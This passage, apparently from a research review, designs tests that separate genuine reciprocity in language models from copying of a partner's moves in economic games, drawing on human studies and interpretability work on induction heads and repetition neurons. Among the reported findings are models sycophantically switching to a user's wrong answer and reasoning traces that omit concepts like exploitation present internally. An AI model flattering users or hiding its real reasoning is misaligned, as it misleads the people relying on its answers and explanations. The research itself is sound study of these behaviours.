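We can also use the answers to estimate how much reciprocity to expect. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time. If it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, it knows the answer in 60% of cases and guesses in the other 40%. A perfect reciprocator with that memory would give 80% of the time after a gift and 20% after a refusal, a difference of 60 percentage points. If the measured difference is close to 60, poor recall explains most of the shortfall from 100. If it is only 10, the model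 usually knew what A had done but did not act on it.

Guesses may favor one answer over the other. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, found that people tended to guess that trustworthy-looking partners had cooperated. Researchers should therefore ask about gifts and refusals equally often and rotate the partners' names.

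Researchers should also ask the model about every partner, because it may remember both moves but attach them to the wrong players. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* includes this kind of error in a mathematical model of people who play several games at once. In the opening example, a reciprocator that swapped the two partners would respond as if A had kept, so it would keep too, just as a copier of the latest move would.

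A model's answer to a separate question may play no part in its choice, so researchers can also question the model while it reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes this method, applied to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 250 games of 30 rounds, with one opponent per game and the last ten rounds in the prompt. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured the model's estimate of which type of opponent it faced, and how likely it was to defect.

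Against a partner that always cooperated, the model usually came to identify the partner correctly and then defected. It did not reciprocate despite having the right information, whereas a model copying its partner's last move would have kept cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong identification, often concluding that its partner always defected. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification of tit-for-tat, the model had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. When its final identification of tit-for-tat was correct, it tended to cooperate.

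Some of those wrong answers were reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat partner has the same record as a partner who always defects. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing whether the partner cooperated in the next round.

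## When kindness goes to a third party, is it passed on or copied?

If A gives to a model and the model then gives to B, the model may have confused the two partners or copied the latest move on record. It may also be repaying A's kindness by helping someone else, as people do on purpose. This is called upstream reciprocity, generalized reciprocity or paying it forward.

Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, describe a morning in 2012 when a customer at a drive-through coffee shop in Winnipeg paid for the next person's order. That person paid for the next one, and so did the following 226 customers. They may have paid because they felt grateful (upstream reciprocity), because they had just learned what other customers were doing (imitation), or because they had saved the price of their own coffee and so had more to give (an income effect).

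In upstream reciprocity, a person responds to help they have already received by helping someone else. Downstream reciprocity means helping people who have a good reputation for helping others. A person who helps to earn such a reputation expects something in return later.

### Why passing help on is a puzzle

The person who receives passed-on help has done nothing to earn it and may never be able to return it. Nowak and Roch modeled this in 2007, and *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (Iwagami and Masuda, 2010) describes and extends their model. With probability q, a player starts a chain by giving up c in payoff to give another player a benefit b. Each recipient then passes help on with probability p, with the same c and b, and the chain ends when a recipient does not.

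| Strategy | Starts a chain (q) | Passes help on (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical defector | 0 | 0 |
| Classical cooperator | 1 | 0 |
| Passer-on | 0 | 0.8 |
| Generous cooperator | 1 | 0.8 |

If everyone passes help on with the same probability p, a chain contains 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) acts of help on average, or five when p is 0.8. If each act gives the recipient 3 points and takes 1 from the helper, it adds 2 points to the group's total, so a chain of five adds 10. But a recipient who continues the chain keeps only 2 of the 3 points they received, and in a large population the chain is unlikely to come back to them.

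Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, show why defectors outcompete upstream reciprocators. In their model, a fraction h of the reciprocators feel grateful at any time and help whomever they meet, which lowers the helper's own payoff by c. Defectors receive as much help as reciprocators do but never give any, so their average payoff is higher by ch, however common the reciprocators are.

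Upstream reciprocity can survive when another mechanism supports it. Nowak and Roch found that it could evolve alongside direct reciprocity, or when players interact only with their neighbours on a line. In Iwagami and Masuda's simulations, it spread more easily in networks where a few players had many contacts. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues studied players who help anyone after being helped, and otherwise help only those with a good reputation (*Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, 2025). In two-player games, these players' share of the population settles at (b − 2c)/(b − c) if the benefit of help, b, is more than twice its cost, c. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, half the population would follow this rule and the other half would defect.

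These models explain how a habit of passing help on could persist, but p describes only what a player does after being helped. A player who copied the last act of help it saw would also have a high p.

### Four conditions that separate the explanations

Suppose a model can give up 1 point so that a stranger, Y, gets 3. Researchers tell the model that it will never meet Y again and that no other player will learn what it chose, so it has no reason to build a reputation. They vary what happened before the choice and compare each version with a baseline in which nothing happened.

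| Condition | What happened beforehand | Imitation | Upstream reciprocity | Income effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | X paid 1 point so that the model got 3 | Gives more | Gives more | Gives more |
| Watching | X paid 1 point so that another player, W, got 3 | Gives more | No change | No change |
| Luck | The software drew a 3-point bonus for the model | No change | No change | Gives more |
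| Other form | X used up a voucher to cancel the model's 3-point fine | No change | Gives more | Gives more |

In the last condition, the model has no voucher and Y has no fine, so the model can't repeat what X did. It can still pass on a benefit of the same size.

If the influences add together, there are two ways to estimate upstream reciprocity:

upstream reciprocity = helped − watching − luck + baseline

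upstream reciprocity = other form − luck

Suppose the model gives 20% of the time in the baseline, 70% when helped, 45% when watching, 25% after luck and 45% after help in another form. Both formulas then give 20 percentage points. Imitation accounts for 25 points (45 − 20) and the income effect for 5 (25 − 20), so the three amounts add up to the full 50-point increase from 20% to 70%.

If the two estimates disagree, the influences may not be additive. The model may also be imitating helpfulness in general rather than X's specific act, in which case it would give more after seeing any kind of help. Researchers could check this by having the model watch X cancel W's fine. They should also reverse the labels for X and the model in half the prompts, because a model that repeats X's letter would otherwise appear to imitate X's generosity.

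For language models, the full set of conditions is so far only a design. Experiments on people have covered parts of it.

### Chosen and random generosity

Sun, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity*, compared being helped with being lucky. Each student met two other players, A and C, who were really experimenters. In the first round, the student received either 70 or 30 of 100 tokens. Some students learned that A had chosen the split, and others that a computer program had drawn it at random. Each student then divided another 100 tokens with C. These are the average amounts that the 116 students in the analysis gave:

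| Who set the first split | After receiving 70 | After receiving 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 52.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| Computer program | 47.3 | 45.4 | 1.9 |

The students' generosity depended on whether a person had chosen the split. The small difference in the bottom row was indistinguishable from chance, so having more tokens or seeing a larger number on the screen didn't make them noticeably more generous.

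Students passed on greed as well as generosity. A generous split chosen by A raised the gift to C by 5.2 tokens compared with the same split drawn by the program, and a greedy one lowered it by 5.5. *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* also reports that people pass on bad treatment.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the tokens with ten interesting jobs and ten dull ones. Students gave C an average of 5.0 interesting jobs after A had treated them generously and 4.0 after A had been greedy. When the program had assigned the jobs, the averages were 4.3 after a generous split and 4.4 after a greedy one. Here the evidence for passing on greed was weaker, because the difference between the two greedy conditions (4.0 and 4.4) could have been due to chance.

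An earlier experiment by Herne and colleagues also compared a person with a program, but found that intention made no difference. Its participants had to state how they would respond to every possible allocation instead of reacting to one they had received. Herne and colleagues thought this might have made people focus on the amounts and overlook who had chosen them. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each student a single offer.

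Sun and colleagues' results don't exclude imitation of a person. A student who received 70 tokens from A had gained from a kind choice, but had also seen an example of how somebody behaves in this game, which a random draw doesn't provide. Separating these two influences would require a group that watched A divide tokens with someone else, and the study didn't include one.

### Receiving help and watching it

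Tsvetkova and Macy included that comparison in an online experiment with groups of 150 people. Each participant earned a base payment and a $1 bonus, and could give up the bonus so that another member of the group could take part on the same terms. The experimenters invited some participants directly. Others could take part only because someone had given up a bonus, which they learned from one sentence in their instructions. Both kinds of participant received the same money, so an income effect can't explain any difference between them.

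Among participants who saw no information about other people's donations, the odds of donating were seven times as high for those who owed their place to a donor (p = 0.030). The share of people who donated rose by much less than a factor of seven. Participants donated 68% of the time across the whole experiment, and only 47 of the 327 who took part more than once ever changed their decision.

Seeing generosity can also make people more generous, even when they have not benefited from it. Some of the participants invited by the experimenters saw a list of donations within their group. If the list had no more than 75 donations, their odds of donating were 11 times those of participants who saw no list (p = 0.043). Longer lists did not clearly increase the odds.

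With long lists, donations tended to fall among participants who had not been helped, but not among those who had. The fall wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. Tsvetkova and Macy suggest that people who see many others helping may feel their own help is unnecessary, unless they also feel obliged to pass on a kindness. Simple copying would not explain the fall, because seeing more examples of donating should not make a copier donate less.

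Even this experiment can't fully separate gratitude from imitation. Participants who were told that a donor had paid for their place also learned that somebody had donated, which they could imitate by donating themselves. A closer control would tell participants that a donor had paid for someone else's place.

### Help that the recipient cannot repeat

*How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks* comes closer to testing whether people pass on help in another form. It reports a study in which one person held a door for someone and a different person then asked them to fill in a survey. People thanked the door-holder more often when holding the door had taken more effort, but they were no more likely to take the survey and spent no longer on it. The favour may have been too small to pass on. The study also compared more effort with less, so it doesn't show how people would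 have responded without any favour.

Larger favours may do more to prompt help for strangers. Iwagami and Masuda cite a 2006 experiment by Bartlett and DeSteno in which people who had received help were more willing to help a stranger by filling in a tedious survey. According to the door study, though, Bartlett and DeSteno's grateful participants were more likely to help their benefactor than a stranger. That preference is evidence against pure imitation, because someone who only imitated helpfulness would have no reason to favour the benefactor.

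Even when people pass help on, they may not keep doing so. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) found this kind of cooperation in a large gift-giving game, but it was temporary.

Animals and young children also show the basic pattern. Iwagami and Masuda describe a 2007 experiment by Rutte and Taborsky in which rats that had received food through another rat's help were more likely to pull a stick to feed a different rat. A rat could do this because it had been helped, because it had watched another rat pull the stick, or because it was no longer hungry. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the helped rats with rats that had only watched and rats that had received food without a helper. The last comparison matters because Barta, McNamara and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperation among non-relatives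 evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, show that this kind of cooperation can evolve when helping depends on the animal's own state. For children, Sun and colleagues cite evidence that three-year-olds were generous after someone had intentionally benefited them. This suggests that intention matters, but the children could also have been copying the giving they had seen.

### GPT-4 and indirect reciprocity

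Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted laboratory experiments for GPT-4, asking it to imagine that it was a participant and to reason step by step before choosing. They reported that it showed indirect reciprocity, a term they use for both the upstream and downstream forms. This is early work on a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

If GPT-4 helps a third party more often after receiving help, that doesn't by itself rule out copying. Leng and Yuan's sample prompt for a repeated game gives the other player's earlier decision as a letter ("Your opponent chose B in the last round"). If the same letter also means "help" in GPT-4's own choice, GPT-4 would give the same answer whether it was repeating the letter, imitating the act or passing on the kindness. To rule out copying, an experiment would need a condition in which GPT-4 only observes help, and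 different labels for helping in the two decisions. To rule out an income effect, it would need a condition in which GPT-4 receives an equal payment by luck.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 could be less generous to a player who had been kind to it. In one game, GPT-4 could give both players 400 points, or give player A 750 and still get 400 itself. It chose the generous option 86.7% of the time when A had played no part. In another version, A could have taken 750 points and left GPT-4 with nothing, but let GPT-4 decide instead. GPT-4 then chose the generous option only 46.7% of the time according to the results table, or about 20% according to the text. In the original experiment, 94% of people chose it after the same kindness. GPT-4 was also less generous after A had been kind in two similar comparisons.

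It would be odd for a model to repay a kindness by helping strangers but not the person who showed it. If GPT-4 did help third parties more after being helped, imitation would be at least as plausible an explanation as gratitude.

A revised version of Leng and Yuan's study from October 2024 covers eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models. In its test of indirect reciprocity, the model observes A helping or harming B, then decides whether to help A. They report that most models responded in ways consistent with reciprocity. The setup tests downstream reciprocity because the model has received no help itself and responds to the person it observed.

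The helpful option was sometimes listed first and sometimes second, so a fixed preference for one label can't explain the results. But a model that is shown A helping and then helps A may be either rewarding A's conduct or imitating it. Researchers could tell these apart by having the model choose whether to help D, who was not involved. If it helped D as often as A, it would probably be imitating, whereas if it helped only A, it would be responding to A's reputation.

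### Newer donor games

Games in which donors decide whether to help a series of recipients mostly test reputation. In the game that Vallinder and Hughes used, an agent that donates in one round receives in the next. The donor's prompt includes the recipient's record and the donor's own resources, but not who last helped the donor or how much they gave. An agent could therefore respond to being richer, but it has no record of a kindness to pass on. New agents can also imitate earlier ones, because they see the strategies of the most successful agents from the previous generation before writing their own.

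In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents leave public messages about how others behaved, so donors can again respond to reputation. Extreme cooperation rates are another difficulty. In one of the paper's comparisons, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time, while five of the eight models never cooperated. No agent receives help to pass on if nobody cooperates, and there are few unhelped agents for comparison if nearly everyone does. Researchers would therefore need to assign help at random instead of waiting for agents to provide it.

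A group's overall level of cooperation is also a poor guide to how its members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in repeated dilemmas played on networks, and found that similar cooperation at the group level did not mean similar behaviour by individuals. A group could sustain cooperation because its members pass help on, copy their neighbours or help unconditionally.

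Existing donor games would need only a small change to test upstream reciprocity. Researchers could give every donor the same resources and the same information about the recipient, then add one sentence about where the donor's last 3 points came from. In half the prompts, the source would be another agent who gave up a point to provide them, and in the other half, it would be a random draw by the software. Half of the random-draw prompts could also mention a gift between two other agents, which would show how much of the response came from seeing generosity rather than receiving it.

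## Could copying circuits inside the network produce mirroring?

Language models contain components that copy earlier text, and these could make a model repeat its partner's last move without using the payoffs. Changing the game can show what a model's moves depend on, but not how the network produces them. To study that, researchers who have the model's weights can examine its internal activity and switch parts of it off.

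### How an induction head works

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that they had first found in very small models. Suppose token A came before token B earlier in the text. An induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer to repeat the pair:

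1. The earlier head adds information to each token about which token came before it.
2. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier token that followed A, which is B.
3. The induction head raises the probability of B as the next token.

The rule works for any two tokens, including random ones, so an induction head does not need to represent what they mean. Researchers detect these heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and looking for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and make it more likely (copying).

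In small models, switching these heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that some heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would let them continue patterns that repeat only loosely.

### What would an induction head copy in a game?

Suppose a model and its partner have played three rounds:

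| Round | Model | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L |
| 2 | L | R |
| 3 | R | L |

The next move that an induction head makes more likely depends on how the prompt presents these rounds. The table applies when each word or letter is one token and the head uses the latest match.

| Format of each round | Prompt ends with | Latest match in the history | Move favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You R, Other L" | "You" | "You" in round 3, followed by R | R, the model's own last move |
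| "You chose R, Other chose L" | "You chose" | "chose" in round 3, followed by the partner's L | L, the partner's last move |
| "R L" | "R L" | "R L" in round 1, followed by the model's L in round 2 | L, the model's reply to the same outcome |

In the second format, a head that matched "You chose" instead of just "chose" would favour the model's own R. In the third, the head favours L because the model played L in round 2, after the same outcome in round 1. If the model had played R in round 2, the head would favour R. It would therefore continue whatever memory-one strategy the record showed, whether tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

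Induction heads could therefore produce mirroring, persistence or neither. Researchers could look for their influence without inspecting the network's internals, by ending otherwise identical prompts with "You" or "You chose". A reciprocator should make the same move in both cases.

Many real prompts end with text that gives a strict induction head nothing useful to match. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, for example, recorded each round as "You played" and "Opponent played", but ended the prompt with an instruction to answer in one word. Any copying there would need looser matching or a different mechanism.

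### Heads that copy meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found what they call concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing". They took each head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared earlier and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. Some heads made both the next token and the one after it more likely, which suggests that they carried the whole word.

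The researchers then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with its average output. Without the token-level heads, models could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate words and supply synonyms. Without the concept-level heads, they got worse at translating and supplying synonyms but not at literal copying. The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-3-8B had to copy a short piece of Python code and instead rewrote it in a more compact form.

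In a game, a concept-level head could copy the idea of helping from the partner's move to the model's own, even if the wording changed. For example, if the record stated that the partner "helped", the head might make the model more likely to choose an option called "assist".

It is less clear whether concept-level copying would work under reversed labels. A model learns during training that the French "pommes de terre" means "potatoes", but it can learn only from the prompt that X means "give" for the partner and "keep" for the model. Feucht and colleagues did not test meanings assigned in the prompt. They also found a weaker separation between the two kinds of head for single-token words, and the labels in these games are usually single tokens. If concept-level heads could copy the assigned meaning, the model would return gifts under reversed labels and appear to reciprocate.

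### Neurons that respond to repetition

Neurons, as well as attention heads, are involved in repetition. Each layer has thousands of neurons, which process one token at a time. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that became more active when a model started repeating itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after.

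Switching off the most responsive neurons reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25% in the main experiment. Making them more active increased the number, though activating random neurons also caused some repetition. In one example, the model finished its sentence normally, then began repeating text from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying from earlier text, not just the use of words that are easy to repeat.

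These neurons became more active as repetition continued, so a long record of mutual cooperation might activate them strongly. They would then make continued cooperation more likely, even after the partner's first defection. This could explain why a model repeats the same move for many rounds, but not why it changes its move as soon as its partner does. Repetition neurons are also unlikely to explain the reactions Pal and colleagues measured in their main experiment, because those prompts showed only one earlier round.

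### Agreement that isn't token copying

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model that answers "B" after a user suggests "B" is doing something other than copying the letter. They gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters science questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They analysed the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer.

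To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output from the prompt without the opinion, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. They made the same comparison with a prompt that contained no opinion but had the letters of two answers swapped, so the model should change its letter to keep giving the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads in the earlier layers mattered when the user stated an opinion but not when the letters changed. Disabling a small set of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the original questions. In the other two models, the effect was spread over more heads.

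The opinion heads had low scores for both prefix matching and copying, so they weren't typical induction heads. They also worked when the opinion shared no words with the answer, such as when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming it. Eight of the ten most influential early heads in these cases were the same as when the user named a letter.

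Mirroring in a game could likewise depend on heads that carry something other than the partner's letter, such as what the partner did, whether the move was friendly, or what the partner is likely to do next. However, this study involved opinions about science questions rather than moves in a game, and nobody in it helped or harmed the model. The result is a reason not to assume that mirroring comes from induction heads, but it is not evidence of reciprocity.

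Similar behaviour can also come from different parts of the same network. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads mattered, and several of them appeared to suppress the original answer. The circuit that produces mirroring may therefore differ between prompt formats.

### Inside Llama-3-8B during a prisoner's dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside Llama-3-8B for the effect of an opponent's moves. They wrote 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In half, both players had always defected, and in the other half, the opponent had always cooperated.

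In the first test, a simple classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt told the two kinds of history apart every time, at every layer. But the histories were so uniform that any trace of the opponent's repeated word would have been enough to distinguish them. The result doesn't show that the model kept track of the opponent's last move in a mixed history, or that it used this information to choose its own move.

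They then identified the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves and set their outputs to zero. Disabling all five shifted the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, and disabling any single head shifted it by at most 0.072. To check that the method worked, they disabled all 32 heads in one layer, which shifted the probability by 0.220.

This is evidence against a simple account in which a few heads attend to the opponent's moves and determine the model's choice. It doesn't rule out copying, because the researchers chose the heads by their attention patterns and did not test whether they were induction heads. Other heads may have carried the same information.

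Measuring only the overall probability of cooperating could miss an effect on mirroring. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.50 after the opponent cooperates and 0.30 after the opponent defects. If disabling some heads changed both probabilities to 0.40, the average would stay the same even though the model no longer responded to the opponent. Researchers therefore need to measure the change in the reciprocity contrast as well.

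Changing a single direction in the activations had a much larger effect. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the whole list of activation values, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos computed this one from the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts. By setting how strongly it was present at one position in one layer, they could move the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925, and the model's text remained fluent.

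Showing that a direction controls the model's choice does not show why the model makes that choice. Reciprocity, copying and strategic cooperation must all eventually raise or lower the probability of the same word, so a direction close to that final step could control the answer in every case. When the researchers repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction that had little effect when they set it in the same way. It is therefore uncertain what the original direction represents.

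The layer-by-layer results give a better clue about copying. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos translated the activations after each layer into probabilities for the two moves. In prompts where both players had always defected, the probability of "Cooperate" rose to 0.952 near the end of the network, before the final layer reduced it to 0.393. Copying from a record of only defections would have favoured "Defect", so something else pushed strongly towards cooperation.

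This late rise disappeared when the options were called Circle and Square. With those labels, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to the label that filled the history. Copying may therefore have more influence when the labels carry little meaning, as with the neutral letters that most studies use. But the repeated label meant "defect", which is also the best reply in a single round, so the model could have chosen it without copying.

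All the interventions were on one small model. The prompts also lacked the chat formatting the researchers used when the model played the game, so its internal activity during play may differ.

### Do written reasons reveal the cause?

Models that reason in writing often explain their moves. A model might write that its partner has been generous and deserves cooperation. This sounds like reciprocity, but the explanation is useful evidence of it only if it affected the move.

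In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 explanations from seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players included older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had to explain their reasoning before each move. Two language models then classified a sample of 3,195 explanations by whether each one discussed the length of the game and the opponent's strategy.

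Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the model reaches its decision by writing the explanation. They point out that explanations and moves varied together. After a defection, OpenAI's model retaliated 76.2% of the time when its explanation considered the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. They also describe a case in which Gemini overestimated the game's expected length and then cooperated, as if the mistake had led to the move.

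Neither result establishes a cause. In that comparison, the explanation left out the opponent's strategy after only about 23 of the 149 defections. The history could also have affected both the explanation and the move. A long run of defections can lead a model both to write about them and to defect, even if the writing has no effect on the choice. Similarly, Gemini might already have been likely to cooperate and then produced a calculation that supported cooperating.

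The classification also shows that an explanation may reveal little about reciprocity, because a reciprocator, a strategic cooperator and a copier could all write "since they have cooperated, I will". One of the two classifying models counted any reasoning that, like this, depended on the opponent's past moves, whereas the other required a theory about the opponent's strategy.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found stronger evidence that the text affects the choice by following one model's reasoning sentence by sentence through 250 games. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating was the best move, the model's probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 before it wrote any reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. Its estimate of the opponent's strategy tended to change first, and its choice followed, typically settling only at the very end of the text. In earlier research that they cite, by contrast, models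 settled on an answer early and the remaining text had little effect.

But the written reasoning left out much of what was happening inside the model. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates from the activations which words a model is disposed to produce, even if it never writes them. Words about exploitation were among the leading candidates but absent from the written reasoning in 73.9% of rounds, and words about punishment in 70.6%. In one round, the method detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

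These hidden words may not be the real reasons either, because the researchers did not test whether removing the concepts changed the move. Their categories also can't separate reciprocity from imitation, since their "reciprocity" group included "mirror" and "mirroring" as well as "tit" and "tat".

Researchers could test whether a model's written reason affects its move by editing that reason. Suppose the model writes that it will cooperate because its partner gave it 3 points. They could change this to say that the partner gave it nothing, leave the game record as it was, and ask for the move. If the model still cooperated, the sentence probably didn't determine its choice. If it defected, the sentence mattered, but the model might still have been following a familiar phrase rather than acting on a wish to repay.

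### Switching off the copying heads

The most decisive experiment would disable the copying heads and measure whether the reciprocity contrast falls while comprehension of the game stays intact. Researchers would first identify these heads using tasks outside the game, because heads selected within it might affect cooperation for some other reason. Repeated random sequences would identify token-level heads, and multi-token words would identify concept-level heads. Researchers would then disable a few heads at a time and compare the effect with disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

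The main risk in disabling copying circuits is damaging the model too much. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, disabled induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and tested whether it could recognize patterns such as XHXH after seeing ten examples. Disabling one head had little effect, but disabling three or more made the model miss most of the patterns, and with more heads disabled, some of its output became unusable. A fall in the reciprocity contrast would mean little if the model could no longer follow the prompt.

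Doan and colleagues found that switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetitive output with only a small loss in pattern recognition. Switching off these neurons is less disruptive, but they are more relevant to long, repetitive records of moves than to a response to one earlier move.

Researchers should therefore ask the model about the game after each intervention. The questions should not require it to copy a letter, because disabling copying heads could make it fail even if it still understood the game. They could ask whether the partner's last move gave the model any points, with "yes" or "no" as the answer, instead of asking which letter the partner played.

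Reversed labels would help to show what the heads were doing. A reciprocator also has to retrieve its partner's last letter before it can look up what the letter meant, and induction heads might do that retrieval. Disabling them could therefore reduce the contrast even if the model never copied a move. Suppose the contrast starts at 0.80 with ordinary labels and 0.20 with reversed ones, as in the earlier example where helping contributed 0.50 and copying 0.30:

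| Effect of disabling the heads | Contrast with ordinary labels | Contrast with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Removes only the copying of letters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halves both influences | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the heads only copied the partner's letter, disabling them would lower the first contrast and raise the second. If disabling them damaged the model generally or stopped it from retrieving the partner's move, both contrasts would fall. Both could also fall if the heads copied the meaning of the move, so researchers would need to repeat the test in a game with unequal roles.

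None of the studies discussed in this section ran this experiment. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos came closest by disabling heads during a game, but they did not choose heads that copy or measure the reciprocity contrast. Chen and colleagues studied a different behaviour, but they made the right kind of comparison by disabling specific heads and checking that the model could still answer the original questions. Combining the two approaches would require histories in which the partner's moves vary, so that the last move can differ from the most common one.

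## How can the tests be combined and scored?

Reversing the labels can reveal that a model is copying its partner's letter, but not whether a model that passes is repaying a kindness or protecting a profitable relationship. Every test described so far leaves some explanations open, and these differ from test to test, so the tests are more informative together.

### What each explanation predicts

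The table below compares six explanations for a model's behaviour. A token copier repeats the latest letter in the record. An imitator of effects does to its next partner whatever it last saw one player do to another. A strategic payoff maximiser helps only if it expects that helping will earn it more later. A repeater of its own moves keeps making them regardless of what other players do.

Each test compares prompts that contain a helpful move with prompts that contain an unhelpful one:

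- **Reversed labels:** the partner helped or didn't, using letters that mean the opposite for the model.
- **Unequal payoffs:** the partner's L gave the model 10 points or took 10 away, while the model's own L always helps.
- **Forced moves:** the software made the partner help or not help.
- **Mixed partners:** B helped the model or didn't, and the model now replies to A.
- **Observed help:** one stranger helped another or didn't, and the model now decides whether to help a third.
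- **Last round:** the partner chose to help or not, and the prompt announces that the next move is the last.

More rounds follow in every test except the last two. The entries show whether the model helps more, less or equally often after the helpful move.

| Explanation | Reversed labels | Unequal payoffs | Forced moves | Mixed partners | Observed help | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
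| Token copier | Less | Same | More | More | More | More |
| Imitator of effects | More | More | More | More | More | More |
| Outcome-based reciprocator | More | More | More | Same | Same | More |
| Intention-based reciprocator | More | More | Same | Same | Same | More |
| Strategic payoff maximiser | More | More | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Repeater of its own moves | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

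No single test separates all six explanations. Four of them predict that a model will return a gift when the labels are reversed, and the same four predict a response to unequal payoffs. A model that responds to forced moves could be copying, imitating or reciprocating outcomes. The tests with mixed partners and observed help don't distinguish a reciprocator from a model that ignores everybody, and a copier responds in the last round just as a reciprocator does.

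No two rows are the same, however, and the tests with reversed labels, forced moves, mixed partners and an announced last round are enough to tell them apart. The observed-help test is also needed if the model might be passing kindness on to strangers (upstream reciprocity), because such a model would respond to B's help but not to help it only watched.

### A design with eight conditions

A small factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors, can bring these four tests together. It is so far only a proposal. Each prompt describes one earlier round of the donation game against B. It then states that the model is making its last decision and that nobody will learn what it chose, so a strategic payoff maximiser should always keep. Three factors vary:

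| Factor | In half the prompts | In the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The same letter means "give" for both players | The letters have opposite meanings |
| B's move | B chose it | The software drew it at random |
| Who receives the reply | B | A newcomer |

This makes eight conditions. Within each, B's move helps the model in half the prompts, and the model's own last move was "give" in half. Researchers should also randomize the two letters and the order of the options. Running the same prompts with more rounds to come would show how much strategic cooperation adds.

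### The regression

A logistic regression estimates how each influence changes the odds of giving. If p is the probability that the model gives:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂H + b₃HS + b₄HC + b₅HSC + b₆O + b₇S + b₈C + b₉SC

- T is ½ if B's letter is the one the model would use to give, and −½ if it isn't.
- H is ½ if B's move gave the model 3 points, and −½ if it gave nothing.
- O is ½ if the model gave in the previous round, and −½ if it kept.
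- S is 1 if the reply goes to B, and 0 if it goes to a newcomer.
- C is 1 if B chose the move, and 0 if the software drew it.

T and H are always equal with ordinary labels and have opposite signs with reversed ones, which is why the regression needs both.

| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| b₁ | Copying B's letter |
| b₂ | Repeating B's action or its effect, even if the software drew the move and a newcomer benefits |
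| b₃ | Outcome-based reciprocity: the extra response when the reply goes to B |
| b₄ | Upstream reciprocity, or imitation of a deliberate act: the extra response to a chosen move when a newcomer benefits |
| b₅ | Intention-based reciprocity: the further response to a chosen move when the reply goes to B |
| b₆ | Repeating the model's own last move |
| b₀, b₇, b₈, b₉ | General willingness to give in each situation, whatever B did |

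The coefficient b₂ could also include an income effect, which researchers can prevent by giving the model the same total score in every prompt.

### Scoring a mixture

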